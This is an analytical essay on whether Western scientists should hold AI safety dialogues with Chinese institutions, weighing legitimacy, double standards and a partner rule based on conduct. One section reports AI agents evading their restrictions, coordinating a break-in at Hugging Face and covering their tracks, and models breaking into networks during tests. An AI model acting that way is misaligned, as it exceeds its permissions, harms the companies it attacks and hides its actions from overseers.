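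Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, used the addresses on published papers to track Russian and Ukrainian scholars from 2000 to 2023. Among those who stayed in Russia, western and northern Europe's share of foreign collaboration fell from 40.7 per cent in 2013 to 35 per cent in 2021 and 30 per cent in 2023. The shift away from Europe began long before the 2022 freeze, but it was more than three times as fast after 2021. The share with eastern and south-eastern Asia, mainly China, rose from 5.5 per cent in 2013 to 12.6 per cent in 2023.

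By Ding's count, more than 5,500 scholars left Russia and published abroad in 2023, and the number publishing inside the country fell by over 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. Those who left kept up their output in particle physics but often not in medicine and other fields that depend on particular patients or equipment. In most host countries they became less likely to be first or last author, the positions that usually go to the people who led the work. Those who stayed published more on food security and the economy, and less in nuclear physics and materials science. Ding warns that none of this proves cause and effect.

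Orlova gives a lower estimate of how many scientists have left since the war began, 6,000 to 10,000, and thinks the loss matters little nationally. At some laboratories in top universities, though, about 30 per cent of the staff changed affiliation. Many of those who left in protest have since returned, because Western posts are scarce and security checks are slow. Orlova also disagrees with Ding about the sciences. She argues that state money and Chinese help have protected them, while historians, sociologists and economists have lost most of their links abroad. Ding's data stop before much of that help could show up in published papers, which may explain why they disagree.

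### Sanctions and Russia's own policies

Western and Russian measures often had similar effects, and the publication figures don't distinguish between them. The reporting by Orlova and Science|Business at least identifies who did what.

| Change since 2022 | What Western bodies did | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer trips and conference papers | Made visas harder to get, blocked Russian bank cards and ended direct flights | Stopped counting conferences when assessing scientists, and tried several for treason |
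| Fewer joint projects | Ended official cooperation between institutions | Required security-service approval for some foreign participation, and banned Western universities such as Yale and Stanford as "undesirable" |
| Less equipment and reading matter | Restricted exports, while publishers withdrew journals and databases | Squeezed research budgets and favoured military work |
| Fewer scientists | Offered some refuge, but with long checks that sent others home | Started the war, then dismissed or prosecuted opponents |

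Sanctions clearly caused the loss of equipment and journals. The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that Russia lost access to 97.5 per cent of the world's subscription-based research. One research manager at a Russian university told Science|Business that it was impossible to buy anything.

Moscow is responsible for most of the fear among scientists, and Western universities could not have removed the danger by keeping their agreements. Orlova counts at least 40 scientists in detention, 14 of them on charges of high treason. Security officers are still pressing signatories of the February 2022 letter to withdraw their names. Andrei Gudkov, a Russian-born cancer researcher in New York, limits his calls to former colleagues to avoid putting them at risk.

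The two causes are easy to confuse in the conference figures. Universities had encouraged conference papers when they counted towards assessments, but the ministry stopped counting conference participation soon after the invasion. Some of the missing papers were probably of little interest to researchers abroad.

### Respectability, policy and loyalty

People who cut ties with a government usually hope to deny it respectability, change what it does, or show loyalty to colleagues under attack. The breaks with Moscow in 1980 and after 2022 did best at showing loyalty.

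CERN denied Russian institutes some prestige when it removed their names from its papers. But the break also gave the Kremlin new talking points. Putin visited the Dubna institute in June 2024, a week before CERN's vote on it, and told scientists there that Russia was open to cooperation. Gudkov thinks journals that reject Russian manuscripts help Putin portray the outside world as hostile. No study seems to have tested whether any of this changed what people think of Russian science, and the invasion had surely done far more damage to Russia's reputation.

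The European Commission's president said the sanctions as a whole were meant to erode Russia's economic base and its prospects of modernising. Orlova, who opposes the war, finds that Russia adapted by tying its universities more closely to the army and to China. The war was in its fifth year when she wrote, but that doesn't prove the academic measures useless, since nobody expected them to end it on their own. The psychiatrists' admission in Athens is the best evidence among these cases that scientific exclusion can change conduct, and there their colleagues had asked for something a professional society could deliver.

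Supporting colleagues under attack was simpler in 1980, because Sakharov and other dissidents had welcomed the moratorium. After 2022, two groups of colleagues were under attack, and they wanted different things. Ukrainian scientists, whose institutes Russia was bombing, asked for a complete boycott. Olga Polotska, who directs Ukraine's national research foundation, said that even individual collaboration was unacceptable, because Russian researchers belong to institutions that are part of the system. Russians who had signed the letter against the war generally needed a job abroad, or at least a correspondent there. CERN's rule gave each group part of what it wanted, because it shut out the Russian institutes but about 90 of their scientists kept working.

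### When the danger itself is the reason to talk

In May 1980, while its symposia with the Soviet Academy were suspended, the US academy set up a 16-member committee on international security and arms control, chaired by Marvin Goldberger, president of the California Institute of Technology. In June and August, the US academy proposed that the two academies discuss disarmament. In December, while Sakharov was still in exile in Gorky, the Central Committee's Secretariat approved preliminary talks for the following month, according to a secret Soviet file in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016).

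The academy had in effect sorted its contacts by subject. The Soviets wanted meetings on lasers, and the Americans could withhold them without endangering anyone. Talks about nuclear weapons protected both countries, so refusing them would have hurt Americans too. Work on keeping AI under human control belongs with the nuclear talks if the danger is as grave as the scientists believe. A keynote at a trade fair in Shanghai is more like the laser meetings, even if the speaker mentions the danger.

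Scientists also have less to withhold from Beijing today than SOS had from Moscow. Sessler and his colleagues expected their pledge to work because the Soviet Union needed Western help to do first-rate science. China needs that help much less, and in the NeurIPS dispute Chinese organisations were the ones threatening a boycott. Refusing to discuss AI safety would therefore put less pressure on China, and both sides would lose whatever protection the talks might bring.

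The arms control talks still had the problem that Dodd had described. The Soviet Academy had to submit its list of delegates and their instructions to the Central Committee for approval, so the Americans would again be dealing with people under orders. But the American academy could control the publicity. According to the Soviet file, Goldberger's committee wanted scientists to pass recommendations to their own governments "without giving them excessive publicity", which left Pravda much less to print.

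## Is the objection a double standard?

Defenders of AI safety engagement say it is inconsistent to object only to Chinese institutions that work for armies and intelligence agencies, since Western companies that sign safety commitments do so too. Both sides also had government ties in the arms control talks of the 1980s. The Soviet delegates answered to the Central Committee, and Marvin Goldberger, who chaired the American committee, had earlier led JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, often in secret.

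The charge of a double standard fits companies better than scientists. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft all signed the Seoul commitments and all have military customers, while most of the Westerners who sign IDAIS statements are professors. But critics often judge Chinese professors by their universities. Stoll held Tsinghua's military links against the Sanders panel. MIT, where Max Tegmark works, runs Lincoln Laboratory, a large research centre for the Pentagon, yet few people, if any, objected to Tegmark on that ground.

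### What Western companies do for armies and spies

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and to refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI later agreed to place its engineers with military units.

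OpenAI and Google once ruled out much of this. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. Google promised in 2018 not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. It dropped that promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it reportedly signed a classified agreement covering "any lawful government purpose". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that under the agreement the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, but Google cannot veto lawful operations. On 1 May the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* named eight firms, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose AI would run on classified networks.

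Anthropic was not among the eight, because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon, but it has also worked for the security services. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

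Microsoft's work for Israel is the closest Western parallel to the Chinese cases. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. In September it cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, saying it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. By then Unit 8200 had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

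### How Chinese officials and scholars put the charge

In March 2026 Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that Washington "asks major tech companies to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). The same month, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned that unrestricted military use of AI could bring about the world of *The Terminator* (Dawn, *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world*). China's Ministry of Commerce used the words "double standards" in July, but it was answering American accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models.

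Chinese scholars and commentators have made arguments closer to the one about engagement. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* quotes the researcher Gao Lingyun as saying that "national security" has become a tool for making companies serve the American government's interests. Americans have long made the same complaint about Chinese companies and China's intelligence law. The Atlantic Council thinks that Beijing benefits from making American governance look chaotic, but that the commentators have found a real contradiction. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a harsher verdict, that idealists like Anthropic are "destined to be crushed under the wheels of power".

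These people were all accusing the American government of doing what it condemns. None of them was talking about safety dialogues, so defenders of engagement have to extend the accusation to scientists and conference organisers.

### Hypocrisy and the right to blame

Some people who make the charge seem to think that American surveillance refutes criticism of Chinese surveillance. This is the *tu quoque* ("you too") fallacy. If iFlytek's work for the police in Xinjiang is wrong, it is still wrong even if a senator who criticizes it has voted for mass surveillance at home.

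A more careful version is that the criticism may be true, but this particular critic isn't entitled to make it. Philosophers call that entitlement "standing to blame." G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher, discussed it in "Casting the First Stone" (2006), after Israel's ambassador to Britain had said that no grievance could justify killing civilians. Cohen didn't dispute the principle but asked whether the ambassador was in a position to invoke it. He argued that critics can lose the right to condemn an act if they have done something similar or worse themselves, or if they share responsibility for the act.

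Some American companies have a problem of the second kind. Thermo Fisher sold DNA equipment in Xinjiang, and the Associated Press reported in 2025 that American technology firms had helped design China's police surveillance systems over many years. OECD's *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a more recent but weaker case, sales to Singapore subsidiaries of three companies on the Pentagon's list, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, and nobody has shown that they helped anyone monitor people.

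Philosophers since Cohen have tried to explain why hypocrisy should matter. R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocrites treat their own interests as more deserving of protection from blame than other people's. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller build on this idea, arguing that hypocrites are disposed to blame others for faults they would excuse in themselves, which denies the moral equality that gives anyone a right to blame. A critic's past therefore matters less than whether she would object to the same conduct by her own side.

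At least one critic of the Sanders panel may pass that test. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists Michael Sobolik, apparently the China specialist who criticised the panel, among those who filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. They filed it a week before the panel met. The listing doesn't give his reasons, which may not have involved surveillance.

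Questioning a critic's standing can't settle whether a dialogue should accept a particular partner, because someone else can always raise the same objection. Uyghur exiles, for example, have not supplied any intelligence agency, so they can object to iFlytek without hypocrisy. Macalester Bell also doubts that hypocrites lose the right to blame, since their criticism can still alert others to a wrong. If hypocrites do lose that right, China's foreign ministry has lost it too.

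The demand to treat like cases alike is harder to escape because it applies no matter who is speaking. If work for a surveillance agency disqualifies a Chinese laboratory, it also disqualifies an American one, unless the two differ in a relevant way. But excluding both would also satisfy this demand, so consistency alone is not a reason to invite a police supplier.

### Can a company refuse its government?

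One proposed difference is that Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, whereas an American company can refuse. The best test of this claim so far is what happened after Anthropic refused.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to drop those too, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic still refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business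 with it.

Anthropic could fight this in public. It criticised the government, kept its other customers and sued in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She struck down one of the two supply-chain designations and blocked the wider bans. She also noted that a day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

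On 25 September, the other court, a panel of appeal judges in Washington, voted 2–1 to uphold the second designation, which rests on a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found it reasonable to designate the company after it had refused these uses. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In October, the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

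Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its refusal didn't leave the Pentagon short of AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said about 90 per cent of the military's classified work had moved to rival models by September.

Chinese companies sometimes resist as well, though quietly. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to hand over customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market flotation of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Both governments have punished companies that defied or criticised them. The clearer difference is that Anthropic could get a judge to call the punishment illegal, while Ant had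 no realistic chance of that. This advantage is real but smaller than critics imply when they say American companies are free to refuse.

### Can courts and the press check abuses?

Some checks on Western companies clearly work. Microsoft acted within two months of the Guardian's report, and The Intercept used the courts to get the Pentagon contracts. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. Huawei's engineers seem very unlikely to do the same in a case against China's defence ministry.

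These checks more often show what a contract permits than what an army does with the software. Judge Lin's order records that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises more, including safety filters run by the company and staff with security clearances who monitor the work. But the government had blacked out the whole section on oversight of the system in the contract that The Intercept obtained. Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) says the Pentagon has told Congress and the public nothing meaningful about its safeguards.

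Even the head of an AI company may not know how the military uses its tools. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an American air strike that killed schoolchildren in Iran, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. The Fudan analysis rightly does not blame AI for the strike, because the public evidence is insufficient. Chinese researchers would probably find it much riskier to publish an equally detailed study of their own army's contracts.

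### Whom do these systems watch, and what happens to them?

American companies' promises mostly protect Americans. OpenAI's contract forbids deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons or nationals", and Anthropic's disputed limit covered only Americans, so neither protects a researcher in Berlin or Nairobi.

One reason to treat domestic surveillance as worse than foreign surveillance is that a government can more easily detain people at home. The police in Kashgar can detain the people they monitor, while the National Security Agency can't send a Berliner to a camp after reading her email. Microsoft can't use this defense, since Israel can arrest people in the West Bank and bomb people in Gaza. The argument is also weaker in wartime. The Fudan analysis cites an American official who said that Maven, now run by the software company Palantir, had supported strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran in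 38 days.

In Xinjiang, surveillance led unusually directly to detention. Chinese documents that journalists published in 2019 describe one week in June 2017 when the police data platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training" and criminally detained another 706.

Researchers commonly estimate that Xinjiang's camps held about a million people at their peak, or roughly one in 13 of the region's Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The estimate relies on leaks, interviews and satellite images, and the authorities have since closed many camps or turned them into prisons. Israel held more than 3,000 Palestinians without charge in 2025, about one for every thousand people in the West Bank. Xinjiang is far worse by this measure, but detention is a poor measure of what surveillance did in Gaza,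 where the health ministry had counted more than 60,000 dead by the time of the Guardian's report.

The scale of detention is therefore a strong reason to treat a supplier to the Xinjiang police differently from OpenAI, but not to treat the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) differently, because the US government has accused the academy of military work, not of any part in the camps. A critic who cites the camps against every Chinese laboratory holds most of them responsible for what other institutions did.

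### The AI agents that broke into other companies

Another argument for the double-standard charge is that the gravest known incidents of unauthorized actions by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, involved American developers in 2026. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), the commentator Imran Khalid describes two incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In one, agents posted about 18,000 times on a defunct German wiki, sharing ways to get around their restrictions. In the other, nearly 700 agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and covered their tracks. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

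Chinese developers publish less about their safety tests and may have had rogue-agent incidents that nobody has reported. American companies also have the most capable agents, so they would probably have the worst accidents first. Rogue agents have nothing to do with police cameras, so citing these incidents doesn't answer a complaint about surveillance.

Being dangerous is a poor reason to exclude a developer. Hardly anyone would ban OpenAI from safety talks over the Hugging Face break-in, which is a reason to want OpenAI there. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese company with a powerful model, but not to a camera supplier without one.

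Khalid also discusses a 2025 case in which a suspected Chinese state-linked group used Claude, an American model, to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic caught the attackers. He argues that screening by nationality would not have stopped the attack, but rules on what companies must detect and report might have.

### A rule based on conduct

Organisers of a dialogue could choose partners on the same principle. They might adopt a rule like this:

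> We will not partner with an institution if credible public evidence shows that it supplied or ran a system for monitoring people en masse, or by ethnicity, religion or politics, and that it knew or should have known the authorities it worked for were using such monitoring to detain people without trial or to choose whom to attack. It becomes eligible again once it has stopped and someone independent has confirmed this. The rule applies to institutions in every country, whatever the nationality of the people monitored. Partners must disclose, in general terms, any other military or intelligence work.

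The rule covers hosts, sponsors and official partners, so individual employees could still attend. It doesn't exclude organizations for ordinary military work, because that would rule out most leading American developers and several Chinese ones, and few people think all work for an army is wrong. An entry on an American list would count only if officials gave evidence for it.

| Institution | Main evidence | Result |
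|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Voice recognition for police, and an American listing over Xinjiang | Excluded until it shows that it has stopped |
| BAAI | An American accusation of military work, without published evidence | Accepted if it discloses any defence work |
| Microsoft | Storage of Palestinians' phone calls for Unit 8200, partly withdrawn in September 2025 | Excluded from August 2025 until someone independent confirms the withdrawal |
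| OpenAI | Pentagon contracts that limit surveillance of Americans only | Accepted if it discloses the work, with questions about foreigners |

Microsoft would contest its exclusion, since it said it had not known what the unit was storing. The organisers would have to decide whether it should have known, given who the customer was. BAAI does better under this rule than it would if organisers avoided every listed partner. They might still avoid BAAI to stay out of legal trouble, but they should then say so and not imply that they have found misconduct.

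OpenAI's result could change depending on how the military uses its models. The Wall Street Journal reported that American commanders used Claude to help identify targets in Iran, and newer OpenAI models have since replaced it on Maven. Searching a whole population's phone records for people to kill would break the rule, but picking out missile launchers in satellite images would not. The public can't tell which of these the military uses the models for.

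The rule's results would be less even if it were applied beyond the four institutions. Hikvision and other suppliers to the Xinjiang police would fail it too, so it would probably exclude more Chinese companies than American ones. That isn't a double standard if the same evidence would exclude an American company.

A fairer complaint is that the rule penalises institutions in countries with a freer press. The case against Microsoft came from reporters who could talk to sources and publish what they learned, while a Chinese supplier with a similar contract might never be exposed. Organisers could reduce this advantage by sending every candidate the same written questions about its police, military and intelligence customers, and counting a refusal to answer against it. Some Chinese and American institutions would refuse on the grounds that the information is officially secret.

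## When is engagement worth its cost in legitimacy, and on what terms?

An organiser who has ruled out the worst partners still has to decide whether a dialogue with the others is worth holding. The fifth premise of the legitimation argument is that it isn't, even on better terms. Some of the standing that Chinese participants gain may do good, although critics usually count all of it as harm. The people who gain it include scientists who want their own government to take dangerous AI seriously.

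### How recognition abroad could help at home

A scientist in Beijing who warns that AI could escape human control competes for officials' attention with people who promise economic growth. When Turing Award winners abroad sign the same warning, an official can take it up without looking eccentric. If foreign governments also want to talk to the scientist, a ministry that wants influence abroad has a reason to give her a title and a platform. She can then use them to press for safety tests at home. If this is how dialogues work, organisers who avoided conferring any legitimacy would also lose much of the benefit.

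The best evidence comes from the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of eight institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues traced its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. In May 2023, Chinese academics and executives joined foreign scientists in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The first IDAIS statement followed in October and the Bletchley summit in November. At Bletchley, the British and American governments announced their own safety institutes, which gave the Chinese experts a model.

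In June 2024 Max Tegmark spoke on a panel at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. The next month the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared for bodies claiming they already were. A Chinese AI safety association launched at the Paris summit in February 2025.

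Singer and colleagues conclude that including Chinese experts in foreign forums and statements "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one that ranked below growth. The dates, signatures and meetings are well documented, but the effect on officials is an inference from the order of events. The study quotes no official who credits a foreign statement or meeting with changing their mind. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. In 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, an advisory committee chaired by Xue Lan published norms that called for AI to stay under human control. Foreigners may therefore have helped Chinese supporters of AI safety win an argument at home, but they didn't introduce the idea.

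Singer and colleagues are more tentative about Xi Jinping, saying only that the association's experts may be influencing the leadership. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for monitoring and emergency response. But a resemblance between what the experts say and what Xi says doesn't show who persuaded whom.

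The same history gives some support to withholding recognition. China was not among the governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to build a network of safety institutes, as DigiChina recounts. Singer and colleagues believe Beijing backed the association mainly because it wanted to join global discussions. If they are right, exclusion from the network may have contributed as much to the association's creation as the earlier invitations did.

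The association's achievements are modest. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that it had no staff or budget of its own, although an official from China's economic planning agency had publicly confirmed the government's backing. It mainly talks to foreigners and leaves any testing of models to its members. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has tested models for dangerous abilities using Inspect, a program from Britain's safety institute. Using it did not require joint public appearances in Shanghai.

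Wagner and Lindblad (2026), who write a newsletter on AI safety in China, reported in September that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI's biological risks. This was the kind of progress that supporters of engagement had hoped for. But in July, American AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which would have alarmed the regulator even without IDAIS.

### Does the standing go to the scientists or to the state?

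On 18 July 2026, during WAIC, the association held a closed evening meeting on testing frontier AI. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao opened it by warning of misuse, loss of control and the erosion of people's ability to think. Engagement is supposed to produce conversations like this. But *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes the association as "Representing China". A foreign expert who accepts its invitation unavoidably treats Yao as his country's delegate as well as a scientist worth hearing.

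The other members also benefit from the association's standing. One of them, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is under the industry ministry and has little connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues report that part of its work serves the military industry.

A subtler worry is that the Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means security, and officials have generally used it for public order. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). If foreign scientists make AI safety more respectable in Beijing, Chen may benefit as well as Yao.

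Specialists who attended WAIC that summer disagree about how far the meaning of safety has shifted (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society heard from people close to the regulators that safety still means security and control of information. He found that laboratories treat it as compliance and hardly think about losing control of AI. His colleague Paul Triolo calls Xi's keynote remarks on safety groundbreaking and thinks China's safety specialists now deserve to be taken seriously. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) is closer to Graylin's view, reporting that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable.

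Even on Graylin's account, foreign scientists probably added little to the censors' power, which was already great. More likely, the state gains prestige from their involvement and they get little in return. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that China's new world AI organisation would replace the association as the country's main channel abroad, which would give the role to a body of governments with other priorities. This hadn't fully happened by July 2026, when the association was still hosting foreign delegations.

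One can tell who is benefiting by looking for rules that burden Chinese developers, such as compulsory tests for dangerous abilities before release. The association's experts have so far secured more meetings than rules. If they do secure rules like these, building their standing will have been worthwhile.

### Refuse, set conditions, or keep talking

Opponents of engagement mostly cite lost technology and broken promises. Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), also published on the website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, cites a 2006 agreement that gave China access to Westinghouse's AP1000 nuclear reactor. Chinese engineers later developed a larger reactor from the design, and in 2014 American prosecutors charged Chinese military officers with hacking Westinghouse. A joint statement on AI red lines gives away no comparable technology,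 though a closed meeting of engineers might. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that he saw no path to official AI talks and doubted that Beijing could be trusted.

None of this depends on legitimacy. A critic who wanted to refuse engagement because of legitimacy could argue that organisers can't enforce terms about publicity, as Britain found with the Chinese vice minister at Bletchley. That is a good reason to avoid ceremonies, but a weaker one to avoid private meetings, where there is much less to publicise.

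Most writers on the subject favour conditional engagement, but they disagree on the conditions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would limit official talks to extreme risks and begin with how to test models for them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explores ways to engage without spreading technology, on the premise that unsafe Chinese systems could harm Americans. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more ambitious and proposes that the two governments share safety research.

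The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk but sign nothing, because AI has no equivalent of the warship tonnage that naval treaties could limit. It also wants engineers to take part and criticizes China for sending diplomats to the earlier talks, though the Treasury now leads for the United States. Signing nothing would also leave a government with no document to display, but a dialogue like IDAIS would lose the red lines that are its main public product.

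Graylin makes the best case for attaching conditions to engagement. He agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives, since it gives up little with each offer, but he rejects their conclusion. He thinks an arrangement is worthwhile if it improves on the present situation and gives outsiders something new to check. His precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their navies while expecting to remain adversaries.

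Legitimacy still matters, as one of his own proposals shows. Chinese contacts asked him most often for companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists, and he suggests a conditional trial with a few non-sensitive firms. Removal would be a far stronger endorsement than a scientist's signature on a statement, because every foreign customer would see that Washington no longer objects to the company.

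Hardly anyone argues for engagement with no conditions. The closest are people who think talks are valuable even if they produce no results. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports this view among former senior American officials. Jeannette Chu, the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going". She added that a country that cuts itself off can't understand its rival's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. On this view, knowing what Beijing is doing easily justifies flattering it. The Brookings podcast *From Geneva* makes a gentler case for persistence, drawing on R. David Edelman's seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security.

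Chu's argument depends on who attends the meetings. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that after the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation was mostly diplomats and generalists and that the meeting never seriously discussed frontier AI. A meeting like that provides little visibility. Dialogues between scientists should provide more, but Chinese participants would be in an awkward position if their government came to see the meetings as a way for Americans to find weaknesses.

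Enthusiasm for talks can also lead Western groups to do some of Beijing's publicity. MIRI, a Californian non-profit, thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a three-page collection of encouraging statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists. The quotations are useful evidence that an agreement might be possible. But the memo has nothing on how China uses AI to monitor its citizens, so a congressional aide who read only the memo would get a flattering picture of China.

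### A worked example

Whether a dialogue is worthwhile depends on a few quantities that nobody knows well. A simple formula at least shows which of them matter:

Net value = (P × R × C) − I × (1 − S)

P is the chance that the dialogue changes what a government or developer does about catastrophic risk. R is how much that change lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and C is how bad the catastrophe would be. I, the image effect, is the harm from all the standing the state gains around the event. S is the share of that standing the state would have gained without the dialogue.

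The numbers in this example are invented. The catastrophe would kill a billion people, and a successful dialogue lowers its probability by one in 100,000. Dialogue also improves the state's image, so foreign governments put less pressure on it, which usually leads to 10,000 extra years of detention. If 50 years of detention count as one death, that harm equals 200 deaths.

| Case | P | I | S | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net value |
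|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 200 | 80% | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| The state would gain no standing otherwise | 1% | 200 | 0% | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| The dialogue is less likely to work | 0.1% | 200 | 80% | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| The image effect is five times larger | 1% | 1,000 | 80% | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| A quiet meeting that is less likely to work | 0.1% | 20 | 80% | 10 | 4 | +6 |

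With the starting values, the dialogue is worth holding if it has at least a 0.4 per cent chance of working, which seems easy to reach. However, a large enough change in any one of the three quantities would change whether the dialogue is worth holding.

For the Chinese government, S is probably high. Neither its new AI organisation nor the UN Secretary-General's visit to Shanghai depended on a safety dialogue. S could be much lower for an obscure laboratory that has never hosted a laureate. A scientist worried about legitimation should therefore think harder about which institution to partner with than about whether to go to China.

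Defenders of engagement have to discount the benefits in the same way. The two governments now hold their own AI talks, so P should count only what a scientists' dialogue adds to them. IDAIS has concentrated on loss of control, which the official talks have emphasised less than misuse by criminals. But Graylin doubts that proposals about loss of control will get far with Chinese regulators and expects more interest in stopping misuse. Beijing may therefore be least ready to act on the subject where scientists could add most. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* argues for persisting anyway, because both countries will need working channels once the risks are harder to ignore.

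Critics can fairly object to the billion deaths, because a number that large lets a tiny and unprovable chance of success justify almost anything. They can also use the same reasoning against engagement. If better standing for Beijing raised the chance of an equally terrible permanent dictatorship by one in a million, the image effect would be 1,000, as in the fourth row. Neither side's numbers should count unless it can describe the steps that lead to them. Dialogues can also backfire. If this one were as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit would be zero.

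The sum also leaves out who is harmed. Everyone would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, but people in Xinjiang would serve the extra years of detention. That may be unfair to them even if the total is positive.

The formula is more useful for comparing two versions of the same dialogue. Suppose that stricter terms reduce the image effect from 200 to 20 but lower the dialogue's chance of success by a tenth. The benefit falls from 100 to 90 and the cost from 40 to 4, so the net value rises from 60 to 86. This makes the fifth premise demanding, because critics have to show that a dialogue is harmful even on the best terms its organisers could get.

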